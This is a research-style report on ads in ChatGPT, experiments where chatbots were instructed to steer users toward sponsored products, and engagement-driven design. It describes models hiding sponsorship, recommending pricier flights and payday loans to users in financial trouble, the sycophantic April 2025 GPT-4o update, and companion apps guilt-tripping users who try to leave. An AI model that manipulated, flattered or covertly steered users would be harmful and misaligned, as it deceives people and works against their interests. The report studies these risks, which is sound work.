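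For now, the matching often looks too crude for that. SE Ranking's prompt about dating apps for serious relationships produced an ad for a clothing retailer, and a prompt about a newspaper subscription produced one for an electricity supplier. But SE Ranking tested prompts one at a time, so its results reveal little about what the system can do with years of someone's chats. Advertisers' tools are also getting more precise. In February OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and by the end of August it was offering custom audiences, which on other platforms usually let a company aim ads at people on its own customer list. How much this weakens the guardrails depends on the smallest audience OpenAI allows, which its announcement didn't specify.

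### Which conversations can carry ads

OpenAI has changed its ad rules on sensitive topics more than any others. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, calling this a "more precise approach", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). It still kept ads out of conversations it considered sensitive. In July it rewrote the health and finance rules to specify which products and countries qualified, and on 10 August it added rules on housing and job listings. At that point it still banned ads for legal services.

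By 20 November OpenAI had lifted that ban in the United States. Its *Ad policies* (2026) allow licensed American lawyers to advertise advice and representation, including for immigration and personal injury cases. Hospitals, health insurers, credit card companies and personal lenders can also advertise in the United States if OpenAI approves them individually. OpenAI still bans political ads and ads for debt settlement and credit repair, and it keeps all ads out of conversations about political campaigning or advocacy.

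The November policy also bars ads from conversations in which the user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, discusses a sensitive health condition affecting them or someone close to them, or reveals grief, loneliness, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship. Unlike the original rule, which was based on the topic of a conversation, this one depends largely on the user's situation.

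Two people who are behind on their rent might both ask ChatGPT what interest rate to expect on a $5,000 personal loan. The first asks only that, while the second adds that she has missed two payments and may lose her flat. The original rule would probably have kept loan ads away from both, since lending is a regulated business. Under the November rule, the first person can see a loan ad and the second should not, although the first may be in just as much trouble. The new rule protects people who explain their difficulties, provided the software recognises those difficulties correctly.

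There is still a reasonable case for the change. Many questions about health or law are routine, such as where to buy contact lenses, and an ad beside them does no obvious harm. Emotional dependence and loneliness can also come up in a conversation about almost anything, so a list of topics would often miss them.

Some of the exclusions probably cost OpenAI money. Lawyers would pay well to reach people in urgent legal trouble, and lenders to reach people who are short of cash. Turning down that revenue would be evidence against Hitzig's prediction. Keeping ads away from conversations about terrorism or self-harm is much weaker evidence, because few advertisers want to appear there. But the exclusions count only to the extent that OpenAI enforces them, and its policy gives no figures on how often its automated checks fail.

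SE Ranking's figures don't show whether OpenAI enforces its ad rules. SE Ranking got ads with 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, but with only 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The prompts were commercial ones that SE Ranking classed as healthcare, and it did not publish the list. They may have included questions like which dental plan to buy, where the rules allow ads. The 28.76% rate for news and politics has a similar explanation, since many of those prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions. Search Engine Journal also notes that the AI Mode figures came from a separate count 23 days earlier, in which healthcare produced only 91 ads. A proper test of enforcement would use simulated users who mention a debt, a bereavement or an illness, and record whether ads appear.

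Relaxing the topic rule did not strictly break a promise, because OpenAI had presented it as a rule for the test and said in February that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". Hitzig argued that incentives would weaken the rules, and an early loosening that admits lenders and lawyers fits that argument fairly well. OpenAI was also slower to inform users than advertisers. It updated its launch announcement three times, most recently on 11 August to add five countries, but left in the original statement that ads could not appear near health topics, which was by then months out of date.

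### Who sees the ads

Lurie and colleagues' audit is the most detailed outside study of how OpenAI distributes its ads. They set up 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online reports that lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads, whatever race they represented.

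For each additional $1,000 in a neighbourhood's median household income, the odds of seeing an ad (the chance of seeing one divided by the chance of not seeing one) were multiplied by 0.98. Over a gap of $50,000, that multiplies the odds by 0.98 fifty times, or by about 0.36 in total. So if an account from a poorer neighbourhood had a 4% chance of seeing an ad in a given conversation, a similar account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have a chance of about 1.5%. The size of the gap is quite uncertain because 0.98 is a rounded figure, and the total could be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.47 depending on the unrounded one. The calculation also assumes that an extra $1,000 changes the odds by the same proportion at every level of income.

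Even a gap this large does not show that OpenAI meant to show more ads to poorer people. Advertisers can target by location, and a discount grocer might choose the areas around its shops. The auction could also produce the pattern without any targeting by income, if companies that sell to people on tight budgets bid more or their ads matched more conversations. The simulated accounts may also have had somewhat different conversations. Researchers could narrow this down by buying ads themselves, giving every neighbourhood the same bid and the same hints, and seeing where OpenAI's system delivered them. If the gap persisted, the researchers' targeting could not be the cause, though the system might still have learnt the pattern from clicks without anyone at OpenAI choosing it.

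The audit found no statistically significant link between race and ads, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

The income gap is probably wider among real users, because people with more money can also buy an ad-free plan. When SE Ranking advertised its own software in ChatGPT, its ads got more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks but very few sign-ups. Its staff suspected that most of the professionals they wanted to reach were paying for plans without ads.

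How often users see ads depends heavily on what they ask. Lurie and colleagues got an ad in just under 3% of conversations. In a review published in June, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, Robinson (2026) found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Games had the lowest rate, at 6.7%. SE Ranking got a rate of 26% using prompts with a commercial purpose. Because the three counts used different questions, they cannot show whether ads have become more common.

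### Trust and revenue

OpenAI's public evidence that ads have not damaged trust consists of two short statements. On 26 March, about six weeks into the American test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. On 31 August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". OpenAI gave no figures in either statement and did not explain what it had measured. The August claim is also weaker, because a measure can fall and still be strong. A low dismissal rate may mean that people like the ads, or that they scroll past without closing them.

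Better evidence would come from withholding ads from a random group of users for several months and publishing how their trust compared with everyone else's. This would show whether the ads people notice reduce their trust, but it would be a limited test for manipulation, because influence that people don't notice gives them no reason to lose trust.

The promise not to optimise for time spent is just as hard to check, because it concerns how OpenAI designs and trains ChatGPT. In February OpenAI listed what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The list left out the promises about time spent and putting trust ahead of revenue, but the same announcement endorsed the January principles as a whole, so the omission may mean nothing. On mission alignment, OpenAI says that ads help pay for better free and low-cost plans. This would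 be easier to judge if OpenAI published how much of the ad revenue goes towards those plans.

OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. It started with large advertisers and agencies, opened a self-service system to smaller firms in May, and had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August. Automated systems do most of the ad review, with human oversight, so the number of mistakes will probably grow with the business even if the error rate stays the same.

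Even so, ad revenue has probably fallen short of OpenAI's early hopes. In January the company expected "low billions" of dollars in 2026, according to Fortune, and PPC Land reports an internal target of $2.4 billion. The annualised run rate climbed from near zero in February to $1 billion at the end of August and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. If revenue grew steadily between those points and the holiday rate lasts until the end of December, ads will earn roughly $1 billion in 2026. That is less than half the internal target and about 3% of the total revenue OpenAI projected for the year. Because ads bring in so little of its income, OpenAI has not yet had to give up much to keep its principles.

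## How well can a chatbot steer buyers without their noticing?

The ads that outside auditors have found in ChatGPT sit below its answers. To learn what could happen if advertisers could pay to influence the answers, several groups of researchers have built chatbots from commercial models and instructed them to favour sponsors. Their experiments show how well active steering can work, but not that OpenAI or any other company does it. OpenAI has promised to keep ChatGPT's answers independent of advertising.

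### An experiment with e-books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most realistic shopping test, two experiments whose methods and predictions the researchers published beforehand. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software secretly picked one book in five at random as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

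Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
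| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People named the books they thought were being promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Placing sponsored books first in a chat did not significantly change the share of people who chose them, compared with the search page. The gap was 4.4 points, and the true gap could be at most about 10 points, given the margins of error. When the chatbot also argued for the sponsored books, their share rose by another 34 points. Roughly 47 of every 100 people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book chose a sponsored one after the chatbot argued for it. Most of the danger therefore comes from what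 the chatbot says, and a rule that keeps payment from influencing its answers matters much more than a rule about ad placement.

The five models did not differ significantly, but only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Stronger models have since come out, and they might steer people better or refuse more often.

In the transcripts, the chatbots used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book and often tied it to the reader's tastes. But the tactics most closely linked to success were aimed at the other books. The chatbots added caveats and warnings to those, or gave them short, flat descriptions, while sponsored books got 67 more words on average. For example, a reader who wants a gripping crime novel might get a warm paragraph about the sponsored thriller and a remark that some people find its rival slow. Both could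 be true, and the chatbots rarely made claims up outright.

The chatbots did none of this on their own. When the researchers asked them only to place sponsored books, they described those books in almost the same language as unsponsored ones.

### What people notice

When the chatbot argued openly for certain books, without labels, only 22.3% of its users reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the hard part was suspecting bias at all. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share reporting bias fell to 14.6%, but the chatbot toned down its arguments and so lost about 60% of the extra choices that open arguing had produced. A company that tried to steer its users secretly would face the same trade-off, though in this experiment most people didn't notice even the strongest steering.

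Labels had surprisingly little effect. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked each of those books "Sponsored", yet more than half the group still chose one. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drop could still be real, since the margins of error allow for one of about 12 points. The comparison is also imperfect because the labelled version ran a few weeks later, with different people. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have seen labelled promotion as ordinary selling and so not reported it as bias, which would make that group's low detection score less worrying.

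People can also miss the label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some versions worked brand names into the answers, and some of those added a small "Sponsored" link below. About half the people who had the link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked it. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, which suggests that people look for an explanation in the conversation.

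Tang and colleagues used two models. People rated the stronger model's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained hidden ads than when they had no ads. After learning about the ads, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are imprecise.

Noticing the steering does not necessarily protect people either. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a shopping assistant pushed people towards one of two products. In that experiment 61% noticed, perhaps because a bias is easier to see with only two options. About 36% would still have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other way, and the effect was significant even among those who noticed. The purchases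 were hypothetical, so people had little reason to resist.

Showing people a chatbot's instructions may reduce its influence more than labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without any label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference, unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

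The readers choosing e-books knew that the chatbot would promote some titles, but they never saw its instructions. If a shop published its chatbot's instructions, buyers might become more sceptical of the advice as well as of the product. Publishing them might not halve the effect in a shop as it did here, because the topics here were political and people may stop reading a warning they see every day.

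Labels can also change where an ad works best. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on answers that differed only in the position of an ad. When the ads had no label, people liked them best late in the answer but thought they were most likely to click on one at the end. When the ads had a label, people both liked them best at the end and thought they were most likely to click on them there. A company that labels its ads therefore seems to have little reason to move them from the end into the body of the answer, at least judging by what people say they would click on.

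### What steering costs the buyer

After choosing a book, participants in the e-book experiments could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had argued for sponsored books, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with the search page, though this last drop was not significant.

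Salvi and colleagues interpret this small fall as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. That is possible, but the test is weak. Most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. A fall of 5 points also means about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. Since the sponsored books were no worse than the rest, the steering probably did readers little harm.

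Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a case where the sponsored choice was clearly worse for the user. They set up 23 models as assistants on a travel website and suggested, without insisting, that the models favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two similar flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The users were imaginary, so these figures measure how often models recommend the sponsored flight, not how often people would buy it.

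On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models in *Just Ask for a Table* and found an extreme difference in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by nearly 80 percentage points, while raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7.

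This spares some of the people who can least afford the expensive ticket. It also means a chatbot can steer people according to what they seem able to pay, using details, such as their job, that they mentioned for other reasons.

When a user asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to say it was sponsored 65% of the time on average. That figure depends heavily on the scorer. When Maier and colleagues had three AI models score the same 1,000 replies for hidden sponsorship, one flagged 5% of them and the other two flagged about a third.

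The replication also tested how users can protect themselves. Without any countermeasure, ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the researchers added a short request to the user's message for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

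That remedy is impressive and takes little effort, but it combines a request for a table with an instruction to decide by price, which settles the choice when two flights are otherwise much alike. Someone choosing a novel or a therapist has no single column to sort by. The user must also suspect a problem before asking, and a table helps only if the chatbot includes all the options.

Instructions from the company were less reliable. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time even when instructed to put the customer first. A well-meaning company could therefore still end up with a chatbot that favours sponsors, unless it tests what the chatbot recommends.

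The worst results involved payday loans, short-term loans at very high interest. The researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, then had an imaginary user describe money troubles. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71% of the time in the original study. In the replication, the two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender as promotion and checked only 30 replies by hand for warnings, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. They did not test the table request here, and a neutral table of payday lenders would be little use to someone better off not borrowing from any of them.

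### Covert and open persuasion

Covert steering has had much weaker effects in politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too uncertain an estimate to distinguish from zero. A finer scale based on three questions showed a small effect that just reached statistical significance. In another group, a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved support by 21 points.

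The covert chatbot had less effect partly because it rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of exposure explains only some of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the covert arguments was twice the average for the whole group, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

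Timing probably exaggerates the difference between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make a covert mention within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times its average, but still less than a third of the open effect.

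A shop removes most of these obstacles. The buyer brings up the subject, asks for a recommendation and may decide within minutes. In the e-book experiments, the chatbot that hid its intent produced about 40% as many extra choices as the one that argued openly, while in the political experiment covert persuasion had only a tenth of the effect of open conversation. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that covert persuasion would keep more of its effect in a shop. The political result is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that slip a cause or a brand into unrelated conversations, but much less so about chatbots asked for buying advice.

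The political experiment also shows that covert persuasion can put users off. People whose chatbot had argued covertly were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

### Choices beyond the shop

The e-book results may overstate how well steering would work on a larger purchase. Participants spent none of their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop can read reviews, compare prices and ask a friend. But the results may understate the effect in other ways, because the experiment promoted books at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote products that suited the user. The task also took about 11 minutes, and a chatbot that someone had used for years would have far more information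 about what persuades them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. The advantage seems to come mainly from how much information the AI could produce quickly, since trained human experts matched it when it had to write at human speed and length. That fits the e-book results, where the chatbots wrote much more about the books they were promoting. However, donating to a well-known charity is not harmful, and people might resist more if the request were against their interests.

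Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI assistant could steer people towards harmful choices in imaginary situations. The 233 participants rated options for a purchase or a personal conflict, talked to an assistant and then rated the options again. When the assistant had a hidden aim, about 60% of the financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option, compared with roughly a third when it was neutral. For the personal conflicts, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics changed these results little, so a company would not need special expertise to do this kind of harm.

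These were small groups making choices with no consequences, and results may not carry over from one kind of decision to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India across public policy, finance and health, and found that the effects differed by subject and country. The model's use of manipulative tactics also did not reliably predict whether it changed people's minds, so counting suspicious phrases in a chatbot's answers is a poor substitute for measuring what people do after reading them.

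## Do companies design chatbots to keep people coming back?

A company can profit from a chatbot's influence over its users even if the chatbot never recommends a product. When people use it more often, more of them may subscribe or see ads, and investors may value the company more highly. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product so that people use it more or return more often. Much of it is harmless, because people return to a chatbot that answers quickly and correctly, but they also return to one that tells them they are right. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

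### How a model learns to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a request, and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

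This can produce flattery. Imagine that a man tells a chatbot he skipped his sister's wedding after a quarrel, and asks whether he was right. A candid answer would be that he probably hurt her and should call, while a flattering one would praise him for standing up for himself. Suppose the main signal, which measures the quality of the advice, scores the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.7, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.8.

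If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.72. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.66. The two answers tie at 40%. An engineer who raises the weight past that point may only want to take users' opinions more seriously, but over many such conversations the model becomes more likely to flatter people.

Return visits can have the same effect even when they aren't used in training. Companies often build several versions of a model, give each to a small share of users and release the one that does best, a method called A/B testing. If people come back more often after flattery, the most flattering version has an advantage.

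Ratings and return visits also come too early to measure whether advice was good. The man can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but he may not learn for months how skipping the wedding affected his relationship with his sister.

### The update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Both ratings and A/B tests played a part in the update. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

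The new version did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update liked it and OpenAI's automated tests found no problems, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

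Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The company admitted in its first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* by the programmer Simon Willison.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good. That addresses the mistake it made in April, if the company follows the rule even when a flattering version would help it compete.

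### What OpenAI measured

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *New York Times*, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, so their evidence differs in strength.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month, and that this was controversial inside OpenAI. By April 2025, according to the article, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

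Four unnamed employees added that people who tried the April update were more likely to come back daily. This fits OpenAI's statement that its A/B tests examine "usage patterns", among other things, though OpenAI does not mention daily returns.

The accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account implies.

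Restoring the previous version did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. It had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. Four employees with access to Slack said that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

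In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company sees its interests as matching those of its users, since people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe for a long time.

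That argument is fair for many uses, since someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet soon knows whether the formula works. But return visits alone don't show whether someone opens ChatGPT every evening for a recipe or can no longer make a decision without it. OpenAI could also keep its January 2026 promise not to optimise for time spent and still try to increase daily use, because ten short visits count for more than one long one.

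In the essay that DT Next reprinted, Zoë Hitzig wrote that OpenAI reportedly already optimised for daily users, and that it "likely" did so by encouraging the model to flatter people. The claim about daily users has reasonable support. Her point about flattery is an inference, and the public evidence supports the weaker claim that OpenAI released a flattering model because users liked it and, by anonymous accounts, returned to it more. Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people. The company withdrew the update within days and later released a less flattering model, which some users disliked.

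ChatGPT carried no ads in 2025, so an extra message from a free user cost OpenAI money and brought in nothing directly. OpenAI still had reason to want daily use because regular users may subscribe and a growing audience attracts investors. Ads would strengthen this motive by making each extra visit bring in revenue immediately.

### Why people prefer flattery

The April users' preference extended beyond one model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with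 them in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants were asked to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed the behaviour of only half the participants.

| After one conversation | Flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one |
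|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

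People may like this kind of answer because it lets them keep a good opinion of themselves without having to change anything. Many did not recognise it as flattery and described the chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, people who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more. When participants were told that the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less than identical advice they believed a person had written, but it changed their judgment just as much.

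These figures probably overstate the preference for flattery, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Each participant got answers that either took their side or disapproved, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect a dislike of criticism. A tactful adviser who raised the other person's point of view might do better than either. Also, the participants reported their intentions after one conversation, and the researchers did not check whether they came back.

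Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because AI companies benefit from it. The April episode partly contradicts them, since public ridicule made OpenAI act within three days. But the ridiculed answers were obviously absurd, such as one suggesting that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Users have much less reason to complain when a chatbot takes their side in a family quarrel.

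### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, so their business depends more directly on attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that emotionally pressured the user to stay.

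| App | Carried ads | Sold subscriptions or extras | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Some of these replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or implied that the companion would suffer. Others hinted that the user would miss out on something by leaving. In about one in eight, the companion described holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm.

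Two apps without ads pressured users in more than a quarter of their replies, while Chai, which had ads, did so less often than either. Six apps are too few to show how ads affect the rate, but these results show that apps without ads can still manipulate users.

The audit doesn't show that the companies intended any of this. Character.AI offers millions of characters written by its users, and a character's possessive replies may reflect the description its user wrote. A model could also learn to produce clingy replies from romantic fiction or from being trained to increase engagement. Companies can test for such replies whatever their cause. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. It is run as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

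To test whether pressure to stay works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics also kept people longer than a polite farewell did, but had less effect. The relative differences are large mainly because hardly anyone stayed after a polite farewell, and the extra time was less than a minute and a half.

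When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, people stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The other tactics often made them angry enough to argue. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to a person whose feelings they might hurt.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, no worse than after the neutral farewell, even though people recognised the hint as more manipulative. The hint was also the tactic that kept people longest. Angry customers may force an app to drop its crudest tactics, but they give it little reason to drop the hint.

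How an app makes money also affects which kind of attachment is profitable. An app funded by ads can earn more from each extra minute of use. An app that charges a fixed monthly fee loses a little money on each extra message, so its most profitable customers rarely write but keep subscribing. It has less reason to prolong a conversation, but good reason to make cancelling feel like a loss.

Many users of the chatbot Replika fell in love with their companions, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Replika used OpenAI's technology until the two companies parted ways. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Charging for access did not protect these users from exploitation, because their attachment made the fee effective.

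Larger companies have built similar features. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message users first, partly to bring them back. The same month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced Ani, an animated companion that became more intimate as users raised an affection score by talking to it.

### Harm alleged in court

The most serious claims about dependence on chatbots concern users who died. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming dependent on a Character.AI character. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no trial tested the claims. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

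OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits in November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company faced at least eight suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. By then, OpenAI had listed the suits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

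In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court, arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

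After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Engagement is therefore relevant to the lawsuits, because a design that lengthens conversations also exposes more people to the safeguards at their weakest.

Beyond individual cases, there is less evidence on whether chatbots cause mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been ill or lonely without a chatbot.

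An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Here too, heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

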